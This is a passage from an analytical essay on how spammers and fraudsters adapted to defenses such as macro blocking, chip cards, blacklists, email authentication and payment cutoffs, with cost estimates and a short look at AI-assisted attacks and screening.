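Attackers' reactions are easier to see when a defender closes off one method on a known date. For years, attackers emailed Office documents containing malicious macros, which are small programs inside the document, and persuaded recipients to click the button that ran them. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an old type of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the more common VBA macros in files from the internet. It began rolling out the changes in 2022. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* mentions a brief rollback in July.

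The email security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, the number of campaigns with VBA macros alone fell from just under 70 to just over 21. Over the same months, the number of campaigns that used Windows shortcut files or container files, such as disk images and archives, rose by nearly 175%. The number using shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%, so there must have been very few at first. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks had started using shortcut files since February 2022.

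This is displacement, the movement of attackers to another channel, target or method when a defender closes one. Here they kept the channel, email, and changed the file type. Most of the switch had happened by June, while Microsoft was still rolling out the block, so attackers were reacting at least partly to the announcement. Microsoft probably couldn't have avoided giving notice, since businesses with legitimate macros needed time to prepare.

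The counts cover only campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers analyzed, and a single large group can distort them. Macro use jumped in March 2022, for example, when the group behind the Emotet malware sent more mail than usual. In April the group was less active and began trying other file types. Proofpoint did not publish the total number of campaigns, so the figures can't show whether the block reduced attacks overall. Its researchers had expected attackers to move to Excel add-in files, but these turned out to be a minor choice.

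### Facebook's cycle of attack and defense

Facebook's engineers had to deal with attackers who reacted much faster. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), describe the software that was then checking 25 billion actions a day on the site, such as messages, posts and friend requests. They divide the contest into four phases that repeat:

1. **Attack.** The attack is running and nobody at Facebook has noticed it.
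2. **Detect.** Facebook has noticed it and is preparing a response, for instance by training a classifier.
3. **Defense.** The response works, and the attacker has not yet realized it.
4. **Mutate.** The attacker knows and is working on a new version.

The attacker does damage during the Attack and Detect phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen Defense and Mutate. The adaptation lag is the combined length of Defense and Mutate.

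In one cycle, attackers used hijacked Facebook accounts to send phishing messages to hundreds of the owners' friends. The subject lines were predictable, and Facebook filtered them. The attackers then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML code and images, and spread the messages over different channels. Facebook responded by relying on user reports and the network addresses the messages came from. This worked better, as header rules had against spam, because it forced the attackers to find networks of hijacked computers to send from.

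Facebook also made it hard for attackers to notice that they had been blocked. If the system suspected an account of phishing, the sender could still see the account's messages, but the intended victims could not. An attacker who sent test messages would conclude that the attack still worked. An error message would have ended the Defense phase at once, and a series of them would have helped the attacker identify the feature that triggered the block. TheMailer, the kit for rewriting blocked scam emails, depends on this kind of feedback.

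Secrecy has a drawback that Stein and colleagues don't discuss. If the system hides an honest person's message by mistake, the sender doesn't know and can't appeal. Operators who hide their reasons also lose the complaints that would help them find false positives.

Stein and colleagues thought speed often mattered more than accuracy. They would rather wrongly flag 2% today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. One phishing attack in the paper starts with a few accounts and grows exponentially within a couple of hours, as the attacker uses victims' passwords to take over their accounts and reach more people. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour. This is the paper's only timeline, and it shows how fast the defender responded. On the attackers' speed, Stein and colleagues say only that the Defense and Mutate phases can be short.

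### Chip cards and the move online

Payment fraud changed more slowly, but on a much larger scale. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. Chips are much harder to copy, and in Britain the customer also had to type a PIN. The British system went live on January 1, 2005, and became compulsory in shops equipped for it on February 14, 2006, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS* (2006).

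The early figures seemed to show fraud moving to purchases where the seller never handles the card. Fraud by internet, phone and mail rose 29%, from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. APACS, the British payments association, concluded that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005).

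That was probably only part of the reason. Remote card fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, according to IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent*, which works out to about 19% a year. The 29% rise was faster than that average, but remote fraud would likely have grown even without chips. APACS said the growth also reflected the popularity of online shopping. By 2008, remote fraud made up 54% of all British card fraud losses.

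The American figures are better evidence, because they are rates and so allow for the growth in online spending. A Federal Reserve (2018) presentation gives fraud in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the money spent:

| United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip payments, share of in-person card spending | 3% | 27% |
| In-person fraud, basis points | 12.17 | 9.34 |
| Remote fraud, basis points | 15.45 | 18.71 |

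Between 2015 and 2016, in-person card fraud fell by 23% and remote card fraud rose by 21%. The Federal Reserve (2018) described the overall rate as nearly flat. Fake cards were the largest kind of fraud by value in 2015, but the use of stolen card numbers overtook them in 2016, at $3.46 billion. Two years of data are too few to tell whether the remote rate was already rising. However, the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows that the number of fraudulent credit card payments more than doubled between 2012 and 2015, before chip cards became common.

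Some fraud moved elsewhere, but chips still had a benefit in the long run. British card fraud peaked at £609.9 million in 2008 and fell to £440.3 million in 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. The 2009 total was about twice the losses in the first half of 2005, so annual losses were roughly back to their level at the launch of chip and PIN, even though people were shopping online much more. Losses in British shops were 67% lower than in 2004.

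### What AI has changed so far

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend their networks, reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes software agents that look for ways into a network and try them out. Developers built these agents for security testing, and attackers now run them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. According to a summary of the agency's findings in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agents are faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run.

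The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, but the NCSC expects this to change if developers start to prioritize stealth.

The post describes a recent trend but gives no numbers. Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. The agency's assessment may also be about to change. On December 1 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) because, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking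 test, which contained no deliberately planted flaws.

Breaking into a network is different from getting a message past a filter, but an agent that learns from each failure and tries again should have a similar effect on the adaptation lag in both cases. It shortens the Mutate phase, when the attacker looks for something that works. It doesn't shorten the Defense phase if the defender can hide the failures from it.

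### Adaptation lags compared

The table lists how long attackers took to respond in each case. A lag counts as measured if someone counted attacks or losses before and after the defense, even if other causes contributed to the change. The table lists drift separately from adaptation because malware classifiers lose accuracy even when no one is trying to evade them.

| Case | Time until the defense weakened or attackers moved | Measured or inferred |
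|---|---|---|
| Spam after a new SpamAssassin release | Less than a year | Measured in yearly steps; the filter's role is inferred |
| Office macros after the February 2022 announcement | About four months | Measured |
| British card fraud after chip and PIN | Within six months | Measured, but remote fraud was already growing |
| US card fraud as chips spread | Within a year | Measured, from two years of data |
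| Phishing on Facebook | Short, with no figure given | Inferred from the engineers' description |
| Scam emails that a chatbot rewrites | A few rewrites | Inferred from the description of one kit |
| AI agents attacking networks, 2026 | Possibly minutes | Inferred from the NCSC's description |
| Drift: Android classifiers trained on 2014 apps | Average F1 of 0.58 over the next two years, against 0.91 with old and new apps mixed | Decay measured; the part due to evasion is unknown |
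| Drift: Windows classifier of the EMBER type | F1 down 4 points in about 18 months | Decay measured; the part due to evasion is unknown |

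## Who paid for the arms race?

Each round of adaptation cost both sides money, but spammers paid much less. They could profit from tiny returns because sending cost them almost nothing. Mail providers, companies, owners of hijacked computers and honest senders whose mail never arrived bore most of the cost.

### When sending pays

Sending pays if each item earns more on average than it costs to send. Let *d* be the share of items that get past the gate, *r* the share of delivered items that bring a response, *v* the sender's profit per response, and *c* the cost of sending one item. The attacker makes money while

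*d* × *r* × *v* > *c*.

The less it costs to send an advertisement, the fewer responses it needs to break even. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) gives prices for junk mail on paper and by email. A paper mailing cost at least $250 per thousand letters, and about 2% of recipients responded, so each response cost roughly $12. Spam delivery cost a little under $80 per million messages. A spammer who made $50 on each sale could cover the delivery cost with one sale in 625,000 messages.

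To find out how rare sales were, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Storm passed its orders through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of them. They changed the links in some of the outgoing spam so that people who clicked arrived at harmless copies of the advertised sites. The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy and ran for 26 days.

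| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that the receiving mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

The researchers counted each visit to the purchase page as a sale, so 28 is probably a little high. The orders would have come to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Online pharmacies paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%, which makes the spammer's profit at most about $49 per sale. The left side of the condition is then

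0.238 × (28 / 82,700,000) × $49 ≈ $0.000004,

or about $4 per million messages sent. A spammer who paid $80 per million for delivery would have lost 95% of the money.

Storm kept sending anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators were advertising for themselves, in which case their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, and scaled up to the whole of it, the campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, with roughly half going to the spammers. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 sales, and chance alone could put the true average anywhere from about 19 to 40. Kanich and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. But even with 40 sales, anyone who paid the retail price for sending the spam would have lost a lot of money.

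### What a filter does to the spammer's profit

A filter lowers *d*. If a better filter halves the share of spam delivered, the Storm campaign's earnings drop from $4 to $2 per million messages. If the cost of sending then halves too, the spammer's return on each dollar goes back to its original level. Recipients still see less spam, but the spammer has no more reason to stop than before.

Defenders unintentionally helped to lower spammers' costs. Mail providers began to refuse messages from blacklisted machines, so spammers needed machines that weren't on any list. According to Kanich and colleagues, this drove the creation of large botnets. The owners of the hijacked computers paid for the hardware, the electricity and the connection. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues cite prices from a market where criminals infected computers to order. A thousand American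 computers cost $130, and a thousand Chinese ones as little as $3.

Spammers can also respond to a filter by sending more. Once a botnet exists, another million messages cost very little, so a spammer who loses half his deliveries can send twice as many messages. Kanich and colleagues say content filters did push spammers to send more, and cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day by 2008. The inbox may look the same afterwards, but the mail provider has to process twice as much spam.

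The other terms in the condition matter just as much. Attackers can raise *r* by personalizing phishing emails, which almost tripled the click rate in the experiment with 7,700 participants. Defenders can raise *c* with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. They can also lower *v* by cutting sellers off from card payments.

Attackers also compare the cost of sending spam with the cost of the alternatives. Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013) cites a Kaspersky estimate that getting one person to click a link in spam cost about $4.45, compared with about 10 cents for a Facebook ad. The Storm data give a similar figure for spam. At $80 per million messages, the pharmacy campaign would have cost $27,800 to send, or $2.64 per visit. Businesses with a legal product therefore had good reason to switch to ads, though unlicensed pharmacies presumably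 had fewer places to advertise. Spam's share of email fell to 72.1% in 2012, its lowest in five years.

### Twenty billion dollars against two hundred million

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised for took in about $200 million worldwide. On these numbers, spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it earned.

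Most of the $20 billion is the value of the time people spend deleting spam. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign blog, retraced the arithmetic. Rao and Reiley started from 90 billion spam messages a day and guessed that 1.2% of them reached an inbox, or about 394 billion a year. At five seconds each, deleting them took 547.5 million hours, worth just under $14 billion at an average wage of $25 an hour. The rest is about $6.5 billion that businesses spent on anti-spam technology.

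The five-second figure is also a guess. The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, writes in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) that he asked a few people and got an answer closer to one second. That change alone cuts the cost in time to $2.8 billion. He also gives the spammers' revenue as about $300 million, while the published abstract has $200 million.

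| | Rao and Reiley | With Gans's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent deleting spam | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Anti-spam technology | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from spam | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Cost per dollar of revenue | about $100 | about $31 |

The figure of 90 billion messages is another weak point because it looks like a worldwide total, given the estimate of 120 billion for 2008. If it is, the calculation values everyone's time at an American wage and reports the result as a cost to Americans. The revenue figure extrapolates from a few campaigns, since it relies on researchers who infiltrated spam operations, as Kanich and colleagues did. It is at least plausible, because Anderson and colleagues put the worldwide figure for patent-infringing medicines, which spammers often advertised, at $288 million.

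A high ratio doesn't show that the money spent on filters was wasted, because better filters can raise the ratio by reducing spammers' revenue. Rao and Reiley estimate that without anti-spam technology people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They caution against taking that number literally, because few people would keep using email under those conditions. Gans concludes that $8 billion to $20 billion a year is the price of an open system, in which strangers can write to you. He wonders whether it's worth paying, or whether people would prefer a closed circle of contacts.

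Gans also asks who gains from spam. Security companies sell the defenses, so a permanent solution would hurt them. Some network operators gain as well. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Avoiding Spam Traffic Costs* (2016) traced the routes that spam took to five decoy machines. It found that networks at the edge of the internet, which pay others to carry their traffic, consistently bore high costs, while some of the networks in between made money from spam and might have little interest in filtering it.

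### Spam compared with other online crime

Anderson and colleagues tried to work out the cost of all online crime as of early 2012. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for the study after a report for the government put the country's annual cost at £27 billion, a figure experts widely disbelieved. The researchers separated victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as those that result when customers stop banking online, and the cost of defense. Defense costs include the inconvenience of missing an important message because a filter mistook it for spam.

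| Kind of crime | Cost per person per year | Cost of defense and indirect losses |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud, now committed online | A few hundred dollars | Defense costs much less than the amount stolen |
| Card fraud and similar | A few tens of dollars | Defense costs about as much as the fraud; indirect losses are several times higher |
| New computer crimes, such as fake antivirus software | A couple of dollars | At least ten times what the criminals earn |

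Spam is an extreme case of the last kind. The botnet that sent a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. If the other two thirds of spam earned as much per message, spammers made about $8 million, and prevention cost over 120 times that. This is close to Rao and Reiley's ratio, but partly by coincidence, because this estimate leaves out the time people spent deleting spam and counts the botnet owners' earnings instead of the merchants' gross revenue.

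Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their table because many entries were extremely rough and people would quote the totals without the warnings. They were more confident about where the money went. Companies and consumers spent about $3.4 billion on antivirus software, and companies spent about $10 billion on other general defenses. Owners spent perhaps another $10 billion cleaning up infected computers. Police forces worldwide spent about $400 million on cybercrime. The researchers recommended spending less on protection and much more on catching criminals, because a few gangs were behind many of the incidents.

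Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached the same conclusion. New computer crimes cost each citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the botnets and other systems behind online crime cost tens of dollars. Clayton, one of the researchers, puts these figures at about 10 cents and about $100 in the slides *Plus Ça Change* (2019). These estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, but in all of them defense cost at least as much as criminals earned from the new crimes.

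### Honest senders and small providers

Blacklists take little computing power because they check only the address a message comes from, not its content. They also block honest people who share an address with a spammer. A small company typically shares a hosting firm's mail server with many other customers. If criminals hijack one customer's account and send spam from it, a blacklist may add the server, and other providers will then refuse mail from all the server's customers. Home users face a similar problem. Cloudflare's *One IP address, many users* explains that blocking by address assumes one user per address, whereas internet providers often put many customers behind one.

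Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, found reused addresses on between 53% and 60% of 151 public blacklists, with 30,600 to 45,100 entries in all. A single entry could affect as many as 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days. These are worst cases, and the lists cover all kinds of abuse, so the numbers don't show how much mail was lost. *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, notes that some users can't get a new address or can't afford one. Of 65 network operators surveyed for the same research, 85% relied on outside blacklists.

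Large mail providers also had an advantage against spam. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees each campaign early and can spread the cost of a good filter over all of them. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send its pharmacy spam to their own test accounts. Gmail let about 0.007% of it into the inbox, Yahoo 0.002% and Hotmail none. The commercial filter at their university department let through 0.13%, about 19 times Gmail's rate, though its settings were slightly more permissive than the default. This was one campaign over a few weeks, so it doesn't rank the providers reliably, but a small organization with a bought filter was clearly at a disadvantage.

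Gans wrote in 2012 that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google all had high shares of the email market because their spam filters were good and benefited from scale. Anderson and colleagues thought that firms like Google and Microsoft might be the long-term winners, because spam drove people to webmail services with good protection. Filtering was presumably only one reason people chose the big services, which also offered free storage and worked on any computer. Someone who runs a small mail server has to keep up with the spammers and persuade the large providers to accept their mail.

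### Writing and reading with a language model

Language models have made items cheap to read as well as to write. Model providers charge by the token, which is about three quarters of a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Prices in 2026 differ widely between models, so the table below uses round numbers for illustration, $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The gatekeeper's model reads the item and a 700-token policy, then writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a verdict. The table assumes a person reads 200 words a minute and earns $25 an hour, the wage that Rao and Reiley used.

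| Item | A model writes it | A model judges it | A person reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000-word story | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | $8.33 |
| 500-word cover letter | 0.3 cents | 0.6 cents | $1.04 |
| 150-word message | 0.1 cents | 0.6 cents | 31 cents |

The machine costs of writing an item and judging it are about the same. Judging a long story costs less than writing it, because reading is cheaper per token. A short message costs more to judge than to write, because the policy and the reasoning are as long as they would be for a longer item. Having the model judge each item several times and averaging the results, as Liu and colleagues do, multiplies the cost by the number of passes. Judging the long story five times would cost about twice as much as writing it.

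Screening the short message costs about 50 times as much with a person as with the model, and screening the story costs about 750 times as much. If model prices were ten times higher, a person would still cost about 75 times as much for the story. Machine screening therefore removes most of the gap between what the sender and the gatekeeper spend only if the gatekeeper lets the model decide, without a person checking the result.

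In the example of the employer with 100,000 applications, having the model judge a 500-word letter from each applicant costs about $640. With 1% of the applications manipulated, the detector raised 1,890 flags, more than half of them wrong. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each flag, the checks take 157.5 hours and cost about $3,940, over six times the cost of the model's judgments. A recruiter who read every letter in full would need 4,167 hours, so the model still saves a great deal.

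The review cost also depends on the base rate. If one review costs *h* and a share *q* of the flags are correct, finding each bad item costs *h*/*q*. A five-minute review costs about $2.08. When 40% of the applications are manipulated, nearly every flag is correct and finding each one costs $2.12. When only 0.1% are manipulated, the recruiter reviews about twelve flags to find one, which costs $25.

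Rejecting flagged applicants automatically saves this expense but shifts the harm to the honest ones among them, just as blacklists harm people who share an address with a spammer.

The sender's own time matters for the same reason. *Clarkesworld* pays $480 for a 4,000-word story, so a sender whose only cost is 2.7 cents for the model breaks even if the magazine accepts one story in 18,000. If the sender also spends two minutes filling in the form and values that time at $25 an hour, the break-even rate rises to about one in 560. The sender's time is then most of the cost of an attempt, and a software agent that fills in forms removes most of that time.

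### Cheap checks first

Even a model that costs a fraction of a cent per item is too expensive for some gates. If a model read each of Rao and Reiley's 90 billion daily spam messages and answered with a single digit, without reasoning, it would cost about $81 million a day at the prices above, or roughly $30 billion a year. That is more than their estimate of the total cost of spam to Americans.

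Mail providers solved this problem long before language models by screening in stages. Each stage settles the easy cases and passes the rest to a slower and more expensive one. With three stages, the average cost per item is

*c*₁ + *s*₁*c*₂ + *s*₁*s*₂*c*₃,

where *c* is the cost of checking one item at a stage and *s* is the share of items that the stage passes on. An expensive final stage is affordable if few items get that far.

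This example assumes a million 150-word messages, of which receiving servers accept 23.8%. That was the share of spam they accepted in the Storm campaign, where the rest failed because the address was dead or the server refused the sender. The example also assumes that a small classifier settles 95% of the accepted messages and that the language model is unsure about 2% of those it judges.

| Stage | Messages that reach it | Cost per message | Total |
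|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the sender and the address | 1,000,000 | Almost nothing | Small |
| Small classifier | 238,000 | Almost nothing | Small |
| Language model | 11,900 | 0.6 cents | $70 |
| Person | 238 | 31 cents | $74 |

The last two stages together cost about $145. Human review costs slightly more than all of the language model's work, though a person sees fewer than one message in 4,000. Sending all million messages to the model would cost $5,900, not including any human review.

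An honest message refused at the first stage never reaches the more careful stages. A simple first check should therefore refuse only what is almost certainly bad and pass on anything doubtful. Many operators don't use blacklists this way. In the survey that APNIC describes, 59% of operators used blacklists to block traffic outright, and 35% used them to send it on to more sophisticated systems. Blocking outright is easier for the operator because the honest users behind a shared address suffer from the mistakes.

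Senders can also create more work at the last stage, intentionally or not, by submitting items that are hard to judge. The growing number of doubtful stories at *Clarkesworld* has this effect because Clarke reads each one himself.

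## Which defenses kept working, and why?

The defenses that kept working mostly took away something that was slow or expensive for attackers to replace. A spammer can rewrite a sentence in seconds and get a new internet address for a few cents, but a seller of fake pills may need weeks to find another bank that accepts card payments. Blacklists are an exception, because they lasted even though addresses are cheap. Proof of work is another, because it would have required computing time for every message but never became a workable defense.

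### Blacklists and botnets

A mail server receives the internet address of the machine contacting it before any of the message, so it can refuse a blacklisted sender without reading the mail. Rao and Reiley report that Yahoo turned away 80% of incoming mail this way in 2011, leaving the rest for filters that need more computation.

By then, spammers had been reacting to blacklists for years. They had once sent much of their mail through open proxies, misconfigured machines that passed on traffic for anyone. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes how blacklists and efforts to shut down these proxies pushed spammers toward botnets, free webmail accounts and even the hijacking of whole blocks of internet addresses.

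To a spammer, a botnet is mainly a supply of IP addresses that are not yet blacklisted. Anderson and colleagues cite prices of 13 cents for a hijacked American computer and 0.3 cents for a Chinese one. The Storm campaign earned its spammers about $4 per million messages. At that rate, an American machine had to send 32,500 messages to recover its price, and a Chinese one 750. If a blacklist caught the machine sooner, the spammer lost money on it. The real break-even points were probably lower, because a criminal can also use a hijacked computer to steal its owner's passwords.

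Blacklists lasted even though addresses are cheap for spammers, because adding an address to a list costs the defender even less and every provider that uses the list benefits at once. But they didn't stop spam, and some of their success came from blocking addresses that spammers shared with honest people, whose mail was blocked too.

### Proving who sent a message

Email originally had no way to check that a message came from its named sender. Three standards now add checks based on the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that others can't forge. With DMARC, the owner publishes an instruction for mail that fails these checks, which can be to do nothing ("none"), quarantine it, or reject it.

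Adoption was slow while it was optional. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2023) found SPF records on only 56.5% of 12 million domains. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo made the standards a condition of delivery for large senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies the rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Since November 2025, Gmail has enforced the rules more strictly and rejected some messages. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, all senders must also keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

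The rules changed what senders did. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures of 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. If both numbers describe the same drop, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. An earlier, simpler rule requiring some form of authentication on every message had already cut them by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Valimail sells authentication services and Google was reporting on its own policy, but other researchers can see part of the effect in public records.

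Many senders did only what the rules required. Gmail requires a DMARC record but accepts one that says "none". Berezin's July 2026 scan of the million most popular domains, reported in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found 458,467 with a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of these had a policy to quarantine or reject mail that failed, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in a month. The most common record, which 58,064 domains shared word for word, contained no requests to receivers. The security company dmarcian also reports, in *The Rise of DMARC Adoption*, that the vast majority of domains that joined because of the rules had stayed at "none".

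The US government set a stricter requirement in 2017, when it ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to "reject" within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. That figure counts DMARC records, so it doesn't show how many agencies had reached "reject" by then. Agencies have to obey such an order, whereas Gmail would have to turn away mail from many honest businesses to get the same result.

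Authentication makes it harder to forge someone else's domain, but an attacker can still buy a domain and authenticate it properly. In Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report*, 89% of unwanted messages passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks. Neil Kumaran, who works on Gmail's security, told the journalist Robert Lemos that it would be "a very desirable behavior" if every attack were authenticated, because defenders would have stronger signals. Once authentication ties a message to a domain, defenders can count complaints against that domain, and they can treat a domain without a history as suspicious. Newly registered domains appeared in 30% of the threats that Cloudflare detected.

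How much this hurts an attacker depends on what the attacker earns. Levchenko and colleagues note that many domains cost less than $1 in bulk. If a $1 domain gets 5,000 messages through before Gmail blocks it, domains cost $200 per million messages. That is fifty times what the Storm campaign earned per million, so selling pills this way would lose money. A fraudster who takes $500 from one victim per million messages would still make a profit.

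These records can also cause problems for honest senders. Domain owners publish them through DNS, the internet's directory of names, and receiving servers have to look them up. Hager and Petrlic (2026) found that DNS failures cause servers to reject mail that its senders had authenticated correctly.

Gmail has recently gone further in relying on the sender. *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) describes a program that started on September 8, less than two months before the American midterm elections. Political committees that verify their identity and meet security requirements can bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering. Gmail relies mostly on recipients' complaints instead, and committees can bypass the filtering only as long as recipients report less than 0.3% of their mail as spam.

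### Reports from recipients

A "report spam" button gives a mail provider labels from many people soon after a campaign starts. Since most campaigns last about a week, the first reports can protect everyone who would have received the later messages. People who report a message have already received it, so they don't benefit from their own reports.

Spammers also learned to vote, using accounts they controlled to receive their own spam and mark it "not spam" so that the filter would keep trusting the machines that sent it. According to Rao and Reiley, 63% of the "not spam" votes in Yahoo's 2009 data came from users who had never cast a "spam" vote, whereas a real person who rescues good mail from the spam folder would presumably report some spam too.

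Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, call this a vote gaming attack. They studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, grouped accounts by behavior, and found 1.1 million that were probably taking part, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. If that is a share of all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly flag 170,000. Rao and Reiley say that spammers created such accounts, while Ramachandran and colleagues describe them as compromised, or taken over from real users. A provider can close a fake account, but a compromised one belongs to a customer whose genuine votes are worth keeping.

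Votes stayed useful because the provider decides how much each one counts. It can ignore accounts that only ever vote "not spam", so a spammer needs accounts that behave like real people's over a long time. The 0.3% limit also makes reports more powerful, since they now count against an identified sender. Someone who sends 5,000 messages reaches the limit with 15 complaints, so in principle 15 hostile accounts could hurt an honest sender.

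### Cutting off the money

Most spam in those years advertised something, and the advertiser had to get paid. Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They made over 100 test purchases and worked with their card issuer to identify the bank that received each payment.

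The sites had thousands of possible hosts and hundreds of registrars (the companies that sell domain names), but very few banks. The researchers got payment data for 76 purchases, and these went to only 13 banks.

| What the seller needed | How concentrated it was | What a replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar sold almost 40% of the advertised domains | Often under $1; about 900 accredited registrars to choose from |
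| Web server | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the sites' servers | From $5 to $200 per thousand hijacked computers, or from $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | Setup fees, and a wait of days or weeks |

If a customer disputes a payment and the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to refund the money. Few banks therefore accept risky merchants, and those that do charge more and hold back part of the revenue for months. The researchers kept buying for another four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

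Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain payments to these banks, as they already did for online gambling. The researchers thought a few test purchases could update a list of the banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. They also expected strong political objections. In some of the countries concerned, it wasn't clear that the sales were illegal.

Companies whose products the sites were copying soon tried something similar through the card networks. A company bought its own product from a site and reported the sale to Visa or Mastercard, which traced the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmacies and 15 pirated software shops for about two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded. They also learned which of the sellers' accounts had drawn complaints,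 and when. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The researchers then checked what happened when they next tried to buy from the same seller. They compared accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that had gone out of use without one.

| Next purchase after the account disappeared | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
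|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

After a complaint, the seller usually lost its bank as well as its account. Complaints didn't put pharmacies out of business any more often than ordinary account closures did, and the difference for software sellers is based on 16 accounts. But moving to a new bank was expensive. Banks that took on such merchants commonly held back 10% of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller who lost the relationship could lose that money, in many cases more than $1 million. The test purchase that led to the complaint cost a few tens of dollars. Here the defender spent far less than the attacker, the reverse of most of the contest over spam.

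The software sellers did much worse than the table suggests. From November 2011, one large software maker complained about all of them and went after each new account they opened, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble at once. On a Russian-language forum, someone wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this pirated software) and reported a week later that all the programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues identified two exceptions, which removed the complaining company's products from their sites and kept selling other brands. This worked because only a brand's owner could make a valid complaint about sales of that brand.

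Pharmacies survived by screening their customers. Fourteen phoned buyers to check orders, and others demanded a scan of a driver's license or a prescription. Some refused cards from particular banks or sold only to existing customers. The pharmacies were now gatekeepers trying to keep out test buyers, and like other gatekeepers, they also blocked real customers. One spammer who worked for a pharmacy that asked for photo identification complained that only about 10% of his orders went through.

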